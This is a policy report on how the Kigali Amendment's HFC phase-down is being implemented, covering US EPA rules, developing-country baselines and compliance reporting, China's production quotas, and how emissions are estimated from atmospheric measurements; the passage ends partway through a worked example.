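*10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger et al., 2026) reports that the United States was still a party to the Amendment in October 2026. The AIM Act carries out the country's treaty obligations and also covers matters that the treaty leaves to each government.

| Subject | Kigali Amendment | US domestic law |
|---|---|---|
| Production and consumption | Limits as a percentage of the baseline | The same percentages |
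| Imports and exports | Licensing and annual reports | Allowances for imports and more frequent reports from firms |
| HFC-23 by-product | Destruction "to the extent practicable" | Emissions of no more than 0.1% of the intended product |
| Dividing the national limit among firms | No rule | Tradable allowances based mainly on past market share |
| HFCs in new equipment | No limits | GWP limits by type of equipment |
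| Leaks and reuse | No specific duty to repair leaks or reuse gas | Rules on leak repair and reclaiming used gas |

The HFC-23 standard sets a numerical limit where the treaty's wording is vague. EPA compares a production line's HFC-23 emissions with the amount of the intended chemical it makes, not the amount of HFC-23 it creates. In 2023, ten American plants reported creating about 809 tonnes of HFC-23 and releasing 43.5 tonnes, or about 5%, and all ten met the standard.

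The equipment limits come from a part of the AIM Act that says EPA "may" restrict how industries use HFCs. EPA used this power in 2023 to set limits for more than 40 types of use. In May 2026 it loosened several of them, as set out in EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026):

- **Supermarkets:** new refrigeration systems can use refrigerants with a GWP of up to 1,400 until 2032. The earlier limit was 150 or 300, depending on the system.
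- **Cold storage warehouses:** the limit is 700 until 2032, also up from 150 or 300.
- **Home air conditioners:** installers can keep using equipment made or imported before 2025, including R-410A models, until the supply runs out. They would otherwise have had to stop at the start of 2026.
- **Semiconductor factories:** smaller cooling systems have until 2030 to comply.

EPA argued that the old deadlines were unrealistic and raised the cost of food and cooling, and it estimated that the changes would save $976 million by 2050. According to Resnick, in *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff*, EPA also expected the changes to add 68.1 million tonnes CO2e of HFC emissions over the same period. This is about 1.5% of the 4,560 million tonnes that EPA (2021) had expected its original allowance rule to avoid by 2050.

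NRDC (2026) challenged the new rule in the D.C. Circuit on 20 July. A day later, 18 states, the District of Columbia and New York City filed their own challenge (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Petition for Review*, 2026). EPA has also proposed exempting refrigerated trucks and shipping containers from its leak-repair rules.

None of these changes raises the national cap, so they do not put the United States in breach of the treaty. But they may make future cuts harder to meet. Supermarket systems last for many years, and those installed before 2032 will need refrigerant long after the cap has fallen again. The distributors' association HARDI similarly predicted in *EPA Publishes Changes to Technology Transitions Rule Including Warning of Future Restrictions* (2026) that higher demand for HFCs would probably lead to new restrictions on refrigerants.

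EPA issued allowances for 2027 on 1 October 2026, so the system was still operating normally. The next big cut is in 2029, when the consumption cap will halve to 90.8 million tonnes. As of July 2026, EPA had not made the rule for dividing allowances under that cap. Firms held 278.5 million tonnes in stock at the end of 2025, about three times the 2029 cap. These stocks could again soften the cut if much of the gas is left by then and is the kind customers need.

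## The developing-country freeze and what governments report

Most developing countries (Group 1) came under their first HFC limit in 2024, when they had to freeze consumption at their baselines. Almost all have reported keeping to it. For many this took little effort, because the baseline formula gives a country credit for its past use of HCFCs as well as for the HFCs it was buying. Governments compile both the baseline and the yearly figures themselves, and several changed theirs substantially after the Ozone Secretariat queried them.

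### How a freeze can allow growth

A Group 1 country works out its consumption baseline in three steps:

1. It averages its HFC consumption in 2020, 2021 and 2022, in CO2e.
2. It takes its HCFC baseline, which is its average HCFC consumption in 2009 and 2010, converts it to CO2e and multiplies it by 65%.
3. It adds the two figures.

As in developed countries' baselines, the HCFC share leaves room for HFC use to grow, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXIV/13*.

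Suppose a country consumed 0.8 million tonnes CO2e of HFCs in 2020, 1 million in 2021 and 1.2 million in 2022, an average of 1 million. Its HCFC baseline is 500 tonnes of HCFC-22, or 905,000 tonnes CO2e at the treaty's GWP of 1,810. Adding 65% of that, or 588,250 tonnes, to the average gives an HFC baseline of 1,588,250 tonnes CO2e.

| Years | Limit as share of baseline | Limit (tonnes CO2e) | Compared with average use in 2020–2022 |
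|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100% | 1,588,250 | +59% |
| 2029–2034 | 90% | 1,429,425 | +43% |
| 2035–2039 | 70% | 1,111,775 | +11% |
| 2040–2044 | 50% | 794,125 | −21% |
| From 2045 | 20% | 317,650 | −68% |

This country could increase its consumption by more than half after the freeze. It would not have to cut consumption below its 2020–2022 average until 2040.

Countries differ a lot in how much room their baselines leave for HFC consumption to grow. *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, an environmental campaign group, compares 11 countries that had submitted HFC plans to the Multilateral Fund. HCFCs made up 60% of Botswana's baseline, and its plan would let consumption in 2029 reach more than twice the 2020–2022 average and still be 15% below the baseline. HCFCs made up only 8% of Guinea-Bissau's baseline, and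 its plan requires a 10% cut from average use.

Of the 73 plans that the fund had approved by then, 61 allowed consumption in 2029 to be higher than in the baseline years. The agency argues that the 65% share is too generous, because developing countries' remaining HCFC use in 2020–2022 averaged only 41% of their HCFC baselines. That average is rough because it uses data from 147 countries for 2020 but only 125 for 2022, and the second group's combined HCFC baseline was less than half as large. HFC demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to HCFCs, such as more people buying air conditioners. But the plans' growth forecasts may also be too high. All 11 countries expected significant growth by 2029, but five had used less in 2024 than in the baseline years.

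The choice of comparison also changes how much the plans seem to help the climate. In November 2026, Elizabeth Mrema of the UN Environment Programme said the fund's investments were helping to avoid more than 78 million tonnes CO2e, allAfrica reported. But according to a fund document quoted by the Environmental Investigation Agency, almost all the approved plans would show a climate loss if the calculation started from countries' most recent consumption. The document warned that this method would leave out the emissions the plans had prevented. Counting those emissions requires an estimate of how much HFC each country would have used without a plan.

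### Buying more in the years that count

A country that consumed more in 2020–2022 has a higher limit in every later year. If the invented country had imported an extra 300,000 tonnes CO2e in 2022 and stored it, its three-year average and its baseline would both have risen by 100,000 tonnes. Its limit would be 100,000 tonnes higher each year from 2024 to 2028, 90,000 higher from 2029 to 2034, and higher by smaller amounts after that. By the end of 2044, that one purchase would have allowed 1.64 million tonnes of extra consumption, more than five times the amount bought, and the country could still use the stored gas. Countries that make HFCs have a similar reason to raise production.

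The Environmental Investigation Agency found unusually large increases in several countries' reported consumption during the baseline years. These increases do not prove that anyone was trying to raise a baseline, because one large delivery can change a small country's total for the year, and some of the figures were wrong. Group 2 countries such as India and Saudi Arabia have the same incentive to raise their baselines until their baseline period ends in December 2026.

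The pandemic, by contrast, left some countries with low baselines because they bought less HFC than usual in 2020–2022. In October 2023 the parties gave eight of them more time: Botswana, Cuba, Mauritius, Moldova, Mongolia, Rwanda, Saint Lucia and Turkmenistan. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/16*, the Implementation Committee, which reviews possible breaches, will not consider whether these countries have kept to their HFC consumption limits until data for 2026 are available. All eight had shown that their HFC consumption fell from 2018–2019 levels, expected to exceed their limits in 2024 and had raised the problem in writing.

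The decision left their baselines and limits unchanged, and the eight countries still have to make every effort to comply. Countries have until September 2027 to report their 2026 data, so the committee may not judge some of these cases until more than three years after the freeze began.

### From the importer to the Implementation Committee

Governments' HFC figures start with data from firms. Importers and exporters need licences, and the national ozone office, usually a small government unit, collects data from them and from customs. It sends national totals for production, imports and exports to the Ozone Secretariat. By July 2026, 167 of the 173 parties that had ratified the Amendment had told the Secretariat that they had an HFC licensing system.

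Reports are due by 30 September of the following year. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), 190 parties met that deadline for 2017, but only 170 did for 2024. Nearly all parties report eventually, and by August 2026 only Armenia's 2024 report was missing. According to the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), the Secretariat considers late reporting one of the systemic problems in checking compliance. The committee meets shortly before the parties' annual conference, so it may have to leave late cases for another year.

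Several bodies then check the figures:

| Check | Who does it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reported consumption against the limit | Ozone Secretariat | Does not catch imports that a country failed to record |
| One country's exports against another's imports | Governments, using data that the Secretariat sends them | Importers named the source of only 72% of imports by weight in 2024 |
| Annual reports against data sent to the Multilateral Fund | The fund's secretariat and the UN agencies that run its projects | The two systems can record refrigerant blends differently |
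| Verification of a country's HFC consumption | Agencies working for the fund | Linked to payments under a country's plan |

Exporters named the destination for 99% of their exports in 2024, so an importing country can use their reports to look for shipments missing from its own records. The check in the other direction is weaker. The Secretariat offered import data to 71 exporting countries, but only 25 asked for it.

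If a country's reported consumption is above its limit, the Secretariat asks for an explanation. Unresolved cases go to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments. It recommends what to do, and all the parties decide at their annual meeting. The committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. In July 2026 a Secretariat official said that, as far as he knew, the committee had never done so (Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee, *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure*, 2026).

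In November 2026 the parties discussed better licensing, reporting and measures against illegal trade. They could not agree even on extra voluntary tools, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and will return to the subject in 2027.

### When the figures change

Many apparent breaches have disappeared after a country corrected its data. The Secretariat's August 2026 report gives four examples for HFC consumption in 2024, in tonnes CO2e:

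| Country | First reported | Corrected | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | 1,184,182 | 652,110 | 655,255 |
| Namibia | 916,622 | 600,368 | 774,924 |
| Uganda | 94,318 | 35,728 | 39,432 |
| Eritrea | 169,266 | 169,245 | 169,249 |

Eritrea's corrected figure is four tonnes CO2e below its limit, which is equivalent to about 2 kilograms of the refrigerant R-410A.

Such corrections can be genuine. Zambia had counted some blends twice, once as blends and once as their separate components. Its corrected figures, which it checked against records from its revenue authority and statistics agency, put its consumption below its limit. Still, a country has to explain a first report that is over its limit, while one that missed some imports and reported too little may never hear from the Secretariat. The procedure is therefore more likely to find overstated consumption than understated.

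A country can also ask to change its baseline. It has to explain why the old figures were wrong and support the new ones with documents such as invoices, customs papers or survey reports. Belize asked to lower its baseline by 67% after finding that it had converted units incorrectly. It sent licences and invoices, the Secretariat's own calculation matched, and the committee recommended approval in July 2026.

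Mali asked to raise its baseline by 273.5%. It said its earlier figures had missed part of the market because its licensing system was not fully working in the baseline years. Its only supporting documents were signed declarations from importers, which the committee found insufficient. Even the higher baseline, about 1.49 million tonnes CO2e, would not put Mali within its limit, since it reported consumption of 1.77 million in 2024 and 1.57 million in 2025.

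Armenia's request for a 56% increase has been before the committee since 2024, and the committee has repeatedly found Armenia's evidence too weak. The UN Industrial Development Organization will now independently verify the country's HFC consumption, including in the baseline years, with results due in 2027. The fund can therefore pay for a check that the committee has no power to impose.

### What the reports show

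According to the Ozone Secretariat, almost all parties have met their first targets. World production and consumption peaked in 2023, then fell as most developed countries' required cut rose from 10% to 40%. But developing countries' combined totals had already been falling since 2022. In its draft anniversary note, the Secretariat called this early decline a significant achievement.

That may be too generous, because the peak year, 2022, was also the last year that counted towards Group 1 baselines. Firms or governments could have caused the peak by stocking up to secure higher limits, but a recovery from the pandemic could have had the same effect. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, and they include China, whose baseline and quotas strongly influence them.

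In December 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency found that 14 of the 122 developing countries with usable data had consumed more than their baseline in the latest year they had reported. Eleven were at least 25% above it, and two had more than doubled it. All 14 either had help from the Multilateral Fund or were due to receive it. The count is consistent with the Secretariat's finding, because the other 108 countries, or 89%, were at or below their baselines. The agency included some data from 2023, before the freeze began, and made its count before several countries had corrected their figures.

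As of late August 2026, the latest available figures still put five developing countries above their HFC limits for 2024: Cabo Verde, Guinea, Mali, Saint Lucia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Together they exceeded their limits by about 1.5 million tonnes CO2e, less than 1% of US consumption in 2024. Mali accounted for about 90% of the excess. In its draft note, the Secretariat also mentions, but does not name, a developed country that missed its first targets. This appears to be Tajikistan, which exceeded its limit in 2023 and reported a similar excess for 2024.

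Saint Vincent's case shows what happens when a country accepts that it has broken the limit. It reported 45,975 tonnes CO2e for 2024 against a limit of 25,280, an excess equal to about ten tonnes of R-410A. It proposed to return to compliance by 2035. The parties considered this too slow, and in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/14* of November 2025 they asked for a new plan, kept international assistance available and warned that they might cut off the country's HFC supply if it failed to comply.

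By then Saint Vincent had restricted its imports to about 68% below the 2024 level. Its 2025 consumption was within the limit, but technicians struggled to get enough gas for repairs, so the government raised the import quota again for 2026. Under its revised plan, it aims for lasting compliance by 2027.

### The exemption for very hot countries

Some hot countries can exempt large air-conditioning systems from the limits if they believe no suitable alternative exists for their climate, according to a British ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 18th October 2016* (2016). There is little sign that any country has needed this exemption so far. The ten Group 2 countries have no limit until 2028, and the Secretariat's August 2026 report did not attribute any country's excess HFC consumption to the exemption. The 2016 deal also provided for a review of whether Group 2 should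 get a further two-year delay if its HFC use grew faster than expected.

### Paying for the next three years

The Multilateral Fund's first-stage plans in 91 countries pay for measures such as training customs officers and technicians, updating safety standards and helping manufacturers change refrigerants. The fund also supports the phase-out of HCFCs. Developed countries refill it every three years. For 2027–2029, TEAP estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. At MOP 38 in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, or 41–57% of that estimate. Of this, $360 million is new money and $335 million is carried over from earlier funding.

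Donors had argued for months that the estimate was too high. In July 2026 Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted TEAP to base its estimate on countries' actual consumption instead of the maximum they were allowed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Australia and the United States said that the previous package, just under $1 billion, had far exceeded what developing countries needed. New Zealand complained that overestimates left large unspent balances. The United States had earlier predicted that the fund would approve little more than half of the money, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency.

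Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon replied that developing countries' technical and financial needs were growing, and that the fund should match TEAP's estimate. Cuba pointed out that small countries face high fixed costs. Even a country that imports a few tonnes of refrigerant a year needs a licensing system and trained technicians.

The donors' point about actual consumption is strong where the HCFC share has pushed a baseline far above real use. TEAP told the United States that it had used baselines because its instructions required it to. But unspent money does not prove that countries didn't need it, since they may have been slow to prepare plans or get them approved. The new funding period includes the Group 2 freeze in 2028 and Group 1's first 10% cut in 2029, and developing countries must also finish phasing out HCFCs by the start of 2030. TEAP expects needs to remain at $1.1–1.3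 billion in 2030–2032, then fall to $600–700 million over the next three years.

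## China's production and consumption quotas

China makes most of the world's HFCs, so its controls affect the phase-down more than any other country's. Since 2024, its Ministry of Ecology and Environment has given producers a yearly quota for each gas. According to official figures, Chinese production is far below the treaty limit. This is largely because the limit includes a large credit for past HCFC production, and the ministry has issued only part of that credit as quotas. The quotas have still held down supply, and prices have risen.

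### China's share of the market

*Ozone-depleting substances targeted* (Hou, 2024) reports that an official of China's petroleum and chemical industry federation put the country's share of world HFC supply at 70%. The environment ministry puts it at over 80% for 11 of the gases, according to *F Gases Reduction Efforts and Perspectives in China* (2025) by iGDP, a Beijing think tank. iGDP also reports that China makes over 80% of the world's household air conditioners and more than 60% of its refrigerators.

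In 2025 Chinese firms exported 273,600 tonnes of the main HFCs in bulk, or 42.9% of output, according to the financial news site CFi's *制冷剂配额收紧叠加成本回落 景气度延续价格上行* (2026). They exported more inside finished equipment, and that gas counts as Chinese consumption even though it will probably leak abroad. Exports help to explain why China makes at least 70% of the world's HFCs but accounts for only slightly more than 20% of emissions of the main refrigerants. The emissions share comes from *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth of world's*, a statement by the Environmental Investigation Agency's British office (EIA UK).

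Ziqi Wu and colleagues estimated that complying with the Kigali Amendment could cut China's emissions by 18.9 billion tonnes CO2e by 2060, according to IIR's *China*.

The *China HFC 23 policy brief* (2024) from IGSD, an environmental policy institute in Washington, reports that China submitted its acceptance of the Amendment in June 2021 and that the Amendment took effect there on 15 September. That month the government added the 18 HFCs to its list of controlled substances, which brought them under its existing regulation on ozone-depleting chemicals. It also planned to require import and export permits by mid-December, according to IGSD's *China Announces Plans to Further Implement Kigali Amendment to Phasedown HFCs*. Production quotas followed in 2024, when the treaty's freeze began.

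### How the quotas work

The Chinese government's plan for 2025–2030, *中国履行《关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书》国家方案（2025—2030年）*, gives baselines of 1.853 billion tonnes CO2e for production and 0.905 billion for consumption, which China calls "use". The production baseline is almost five times that of the United States, and the consumption baseline is three times the US figure.

The ministry released its first quota plan on 6 November 2023, according to Climate Cooperation China's *Quota Allocation Plan for HFC in 2024 released*. The plan set the production ceiling at the full baseline and allowed factories to sell up to 895 million tonnes CO2e within China, which left 10 million tonnes for imports. ChemRadar's *China Establishes HFCs Quota* (2023) gives the import quota as 100 million tonnes, but this looks like a slip, because domestic sales and imports would then exceed the consumption limit.

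The ministry's draft of that plan, *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, explains how it divides the total. For every gas except HFC-23, it works out a producer's quotas in three steps:

1. It averages the firm's output of the gas in 2020, 2021 and 2022. This is the firm's production quota.
2. It divides that average by national average output of the gas, then multiplies the result by the country's average exports of it.
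3. It subtracts the answer from the production quota. The remainder is the most the firm can sell within China.

Suppose a firm made 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 tonnes of HFC-32 in the three years. Its production quota is the average, 10,000 tonnes. If China made 200,000 tonnes a year and exported 60,000, the firm's share of output is 5% and its assumed exports are 3,000 tonnes, so it can sell 7,000 tonnes at home. Because the formula uses national exports, a firm that had sold everything to Chinese customers would get the same domestic quota as one with the same output that had exported half.

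Each importer receives a quota equal to its average imports over the same three years, measured in CO2e, and can use it for any HFC. The draft set aside a further 20% for firms that had not imported before. Producers of HFC-23 apply for the amount their customers need, and the ministry reviews each request.

A Chinese producer has less freedom than an American one to switch to a gas with a lower GWP. Under the draft plan, it could exchange quotas for one gas with another producer, tonne for tonne, if the ministry approved. It could convert its own quota from one gas to another only when it applied for the year's quotas, and the conversion could not raise its total CO2e or add more than 10% to its quota for any gas. The ministry later raised the 10% limit for 2026, according to Stock News' *Guosen Securities* (2025), and the limit for 2027 is 30%, according to CFi's *永和股份三代制冷剂量价双升 配额刚性支撑长期涨价*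 (2026).

The ministry gave its reasons in an explanatory note to the draft, *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*. It had managed ozone-depleting chemicals gas by gas for more than 20 years, and it feared large price swings if producers suddenly switched between gases. But this approach also gives firms less reason to move towards gases with lower GWPs.

### Quota totals from 2024 to 2027

The national ceiling has stayed at the baseline every year, but the ministry issues quotas for less than that. Production quotas for 2026 were 797,845 tonnes of gas, 5,963 tonnes more than in 2025, according to CHEAA, the Chinese appliance makers' association. In September 2026 the ministry cut the 2026 total by 1,141 tonnes and slightly raised the amount for domestic sale, as Yicai's *华泰证券：看好HFCs产业链保持较高景气* (2026) reported.

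The production ceiling for 2027 is again 1.853 billion tonnes CO2e, and the domestic and import quotas are unchanged, according to CFi's *三代制冷剂出口回暖 配额刚性支撑景气延续* (2026). But vice-minister Xu Bijiu expects production quotas to be at least 380 million tonnes below the treaty ceiling, according to Zhang's *生态环境部：“十五五”时期将严格落实氢氟碳化物总量控制和配额许可管理* (2026). That would leave firms at most about 1.47 billion tonnes, or 79% of the ceiling.

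### Inspections and penalties

Under the draft plan, a producer gets no HFC quota if it has dismantled its plant, or if inspectors have caught it using the plant to make ozone-depleting substances illegally. Such a producer also can't obtain quota from other firms.

The national plan directs inspectors to focus on seven provinces where firms make or use a lot of controlled gas, and to refer suspected crimes to the judicial authorities. It also encourages rewards for informants. Sellers must register, and Shanghai requires them to keep records for at least three years, according to the city environment bureau's *关于贯彻落实《中国履行〈关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书〉国家方案（2025—2030年）》的通知* (2025). Since March 2026, a ministry circular has covered the gases from production to disposal, as IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* describes.

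Inspectors need to know how much gas a factory makes and what each batch is for. Yonghe, one of the five largest quota holders, made 47,948 tonnes of HFC-152a in 2025 with a quota of 11,701 tonnes. This was legal because it made 81% of the gas as feedstock, which the treaty limit does not cover. The figures come from Yonghe's stock exchange filing, *浙江永和制冷股份有限公司向不特定对象发行可转换公司债券的审核中心意见落实函之回复报告* (2026). A firm that sold feedstock gas as refrigerant could exceed its quota without making more gas than it declared.

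### Did producers raise output to win quotas?

In its explanatory note, the ministry says that producers kept HFCs in plentiful supply during 2020–2022 to increase their quotas. This is strong evidence, because the ministry had little to gain from saying so. The note also describes prices in those years as relatively stable and demand as levelling off, and it warns against adding to the oversupply.

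Capacity figures fit this account, although they come from one company and from the year after the baseline period. In 2023, when no production quotas applied, Yonghe had capacity for about 46,700 tonnes of HFC-32 at two plants but made only 13,300. The firm had evidently built much more capacity than it could profitably use. A producer with idle equipment can raise output cheaply, and has reason to if a larger quota might follow.

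Not all of the growth was strategic. Use of HFC-23, mainly for etching semiconductors, rose from 1,180 tonnes in 2020 to 2,000 tonnes in 2022, which the ministry attributed to the growth of the chip industry. HFCs were also replacing HCFCs in new equipment, and sales may have recovered after the first year of the pandemic. The explanatory note does not estimate how much each cause contributed.

Before setting the baseline, the ministry had outside auditors check the 2020–2022 data of every HFC producer in the country. Such checks make it harder for a firm to claim output that never existed, but they are much less effective against gas that a firm made only in the hope of getting a quota.

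The ministry limited the effect on the market by not allocating all of the HCFC part of the baseline in 2024, partly to avoid making the surplus worse.

### Rising prices

HFC prices have risen since the quotas began. Yonghe reported that industry sales volumes fell after 2024 while prices went up every year. Its gross profit on pure HFCs rose from 111 million yuan in 2023 to 607 million in 2025. According to CFi, export prices in October 2026 were 5.9% higher than a year earlier for HFC-32 and 20.4% higher for HFC-134a.

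Demand does not easily explain the latest price increases. Chinese air-conditioner output fell by 15.5% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, yet CFi reported that average prices of HFC-32 and HFC-125 rose from the previous quarter. More expensive raw materials may have contributed, since sulphur, sulphuric acid and hydrofluoric acid prices had also been high before falling back. But at least some quotas clearly limit output. In 2025 Yonghe used 99% of its HFC-32 quota, while its largest HFC-32 plant ran at about 5% of capacity.

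Because the ministry allocates quotas by past output, the firms that made the most gas in 2020–2022 now gain the most from the shortage. The higher prices give buyers a reason to repair leaks, reuse old gas or choose other refrigerants, and give producers elsewhere a reason to expand. Indian firms plan another 70,000 tonnes of HFC-32 capacity, although CFi doubts all of it will operate as planned. India has no HFC limit until 2028, so new output there could replace some of the gas China holds back.

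### How far below the limit?

In September 2026 Xu said that China's cumulative production had been 1.185 billion tonnes CO2e below its treaty targets, and its cumulative use 0.759 billion tonnes below. The Chinese report from Xinhua, the state news agency, *中国超额完成《基加利修正案》阶段履约目标* (Zou and Gao, 2026), compares the totals with the treaty targets. The English report, *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (Xinhua, 2026), says that China reduced production and use by these amounts "compared with its baseline levels". Both are correct because the targets equal the baseline until 2029, but a reader of the English report could easily think that China had cut its output by more than a billion tonnes.

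The statement gives no yearly figures. If it covers 2024–2026, the production gap averages 395 million tonnes a year, which is close to the 380 million that Xu expects for 2027. The 2026 part must then be partly a forecast or a count of quotas, because the year had not ended. On that assumption, the figures compare with the limits as follows:

| Billion tonnes CO2e a year | Production | Use |
|---|---|---|
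| Limit, 2024–2028 | 1.853 | 0.905 |
| Average amount below the limit | 0.395 | 0.253 |
| Implied average, 2024–2026 | 1.458 | 0.652 |
| Limit, 2029–2034 | 1.668 | 0.815 |
| Limit, 2035–2039 | 1.297 | 0.634 |

The gap between China's production quotas and its limit comes mostly from the HCFC share of the limit. The ministry's formula gives each firm its average output from the baseline years, and the ministry then decides how much of the HCFC share to add. Even if every firm uses its whole quota under this formula, the country stays well below its limit.

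A rough calculation shows how large the HCFC part could be. The national plan gives China's HCFC production baseline as 29,100 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. If all of it had been HCFC-22, the sum would be:

29,100 ÷ 0.055 × 1,810 × 65% ≈ 620 million tonnes CO2e

The true figure is probably lower, because the baseline also included HCFC-141b, which does more harm to ozone and less to the climate. At 620 million tonnes, average HFC production in 2020–2022 would have been about 1.23 billion tonnes, less than the implied average since 2024. The official totals therefore do not show that China makes less HFC than it did in the baseline years.

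There is better evidence of a real fall in use. China's consumption in 2023 was 769 million tonnes, according to EIA UK, so an average of 652 million since then would be a drop of about 15%. Some of that drop may be temporary, because buyers had a reason to stock up in 2023 before the quotas began, as American firms did in 2021.

The ministry also deserves some credit for the production gap. It could legally have issued quotas for hundreds of millions of tonnes more each year, and the rise in prices suggests that firms would have sold some of the extra.

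### The first cut and the plan to 2030

In 2029, China's production and consumption limits fall to 90% of the baselines. If the implied averages are right, both are already below those limits, production by about 13% and consumption by 20%. EIA UK pointed out that even the higher consumption of 2023 was 45 million tonnes below the 2029 limit. The limits would not require cuts from recent levels until 2035, when production would have to be about 11% lower and consumption 3% lower.

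Until then, bans on particular products may change the market more than the national limit does. The national plan sets these dates:

| From | Product | Refrigerants no longer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Refrigerators and freezers made by the home appliance industry | All HFCs |
| January 2029 | Most room air conditioners for sale in China | GWP above 750 |
| January 2029 | Some commercial air conditioners of up to 12 kW | GWP above 750 |
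| January 2029 | Most other commercial cooling equipment | GWP above 2,500 |
| July 2029 | Air conditioning in newly approved passenger car models | GWP above 150 |

The room air-conditioner rule excludes R-410A but allows HFC-32. It applies only to units for the Chinese market, so factories can keep filling exported units with R-410A if the destination country allows it. The car rule is stricter and excludes HFC-134a, although models that already have approval can keep using it.

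The plan also directs officials to study limits on new projects that use HFCs. Shanghai has gone further on production and banned building or expanding plants that make HFCs for refrigerants, foam and similar uses.

Most of the evidence on China's compliance still comes from its own ministry and firms. In its national plan, China promises to expand the network of stations that measure controlled gases in the air and to improve the models that estimate emissions from the readings.

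## How emissions are calculated from measurements of the air

Scientists can use measurements of the air to check reported emissions without relying on a government's own records. One method calculates the world's total emissions of a gas from how fast it builds up in clean air, far from factories and cities. Another estimates emissions from a particular area, using the bursts of polluted air that reach a station downwind. The global total is more certain than the regional estimates, but it gives almost no information about where the gas came from.

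### The global total

Gas that enters the atmosphere either stays there or breaks down. The world's emissions in a year therefore equal the increase in the amount in the air plus the amount destroyed:

E = m × (dC/dt + C/τ)

- E is emissions, in thousand tonnes a year.
- C is the average concentration of the gas, in parts per trillion (molecules of the gas per trillion molecules of air).
- dC/dt is the growth in that concentration over a year.
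- τ is the atmospheric lifetime in years. Chemical reactions destroy a fraction 1/τ of the gas each year.
- m is the mass of gas, in thousand tonnes, that raises the concentration by one part per trillion.

m depends on the weight of the molecule. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air (a mole is a fixed number of molecules), so one part per trillion is 1.77 × 10⁸ moles. A mole of HFC-23 weighs 70 grams, which makes m about 12,400 tonnes.

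The other inputs for 2023 come from Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, a report by the Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel. HFC-23 averaged 36.8 parts per trillion that year and grew by 0.97. With a lifetime of 228 years, the sum is:

12.4 × (0.97 + 36.8/228) ≈ 14.0 thousand tonnes

The panel's own estimate, from a fuller calculation, is 14.2 ± 0.7 thousand tonnes. The formula also comes close for 2018. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) reports a concentration of 31.1 parts per trillion that year, and growth of 1.1 parts per trillion. From those figures the formula gives emissions of 15.3 thousand tonnes, compared with the paper's estimate of 15.9 ± 0.9. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues,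 2024) reports that emissions peaked in 2019 at 17.3 ± 0.8 thousand tonnes. At a concentration of about 32 parts per trillion, that implies growth of roughly 1.25 parts per trillion in the year.

The destruction term accounts for only 2.0 of the 14.0 thousand tonnes of HFC-23 emissions calculated for 2023, so a 10% error in the lifetime would change the total by about 0.2 thousand tonnes. The lifetime matters much more for HFC-134a, which lasts 14 years, because the atmosphere destroys about 7% of it a year, compared with 0.4% of HFC-23. HFC-23 kept accumulating after its emissions began to fall because they still exceeded the amount destroyed. At the 2023 concentration, emissions would have to fall to about 2.0 thousand tonnes a year for the level to stop rising.

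### Measuring clean air

The global estimates for HFC-23 use measurements from five remote stations, in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. At each station, an instrument called Medusa samples the air up to 12 times a day, separates the gases and identifies them by mass. It measures a reference gas of known concentration before and after every sample. Each week, staff compare that reference gas with another standard, which is linked by a series of comparisons to mixtures a laboratory prepared by weight. Stanley and colleagues put the precision of the daily reference measurements at about 0.5–1%.

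Scientists remove the readings that local pollution has affected and average the rest by month. They feed the averages into a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes, with three layers in each of four bands of latitude. The model simulates how air moves between the boxes and how chemical reactions destroy some of the gas. A statistical program then finds the yearly emissions that make the model best match the measurements.

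This calculation has several sources of error. One is calibration. If the standards were 2% too high, the concentration, its growth and the estimated emissions would also be 2% too high. Another is that the model repeats the same winds every year, so the effect of unusual winds can be mistaken for a change in emissions. The program also starts by assuming that emissions do not change much from one year to the next, which may smooth out a sudden change.

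Yearly growth can be measured more precisely than the concentration itself. Montzka and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.9 parts per trillion for the 2023 average but only 0.04 for the growth since 2022. An error in the standards affects both years almost equally, so subtracting one year from the other mostly cancels it.

There are also two independent checks. One is a Canadian satellite, SCISAT, which measures HFC-23 high in the atmosphere over the tropics and subtropics. Its data show average growth of 1.03 parts per trillion a year between 2012 and 2024, compared with 1.07 at the surface stations. The other check is the difference in concentration between the hemispheres. Most HFC-23 comes from the north and takes time to reach the south, so higher emissions widen the difference. It fell from a peak of 1.40 parts per trillion in 2019 to 1.13 in 2023, as one would expect if northern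 emissions had fallen.

### Tracing emissions to a region

To locate emissions, scientists turn to the polluted air that the global method leaves out. The technique is called inversion, because it works backwards from the readings to their causes:

1. A station measures the gas many times a day, and analysts subtract the clean-air background to find the size of each pollution peak.
2. A weather model traces the air backwards from the station. It calculates how much a tonne of emissions in each area would have added to each reading.
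3. The analysts supply a starting map of emissions, usually from an inventory or an earlier study.
4. A statistical program adjusts the map until it explains the readings as well as possible.

Suppose there are only two areas, A and B, and the station takes one reading on each of two days. The table shows the weather model's estimate of how much each area adds to each reading, in parts per trillion, for every 1,000 tonnes it emits in a year.

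| | From A | From B | Recorded peak |
|---|---|---|---|
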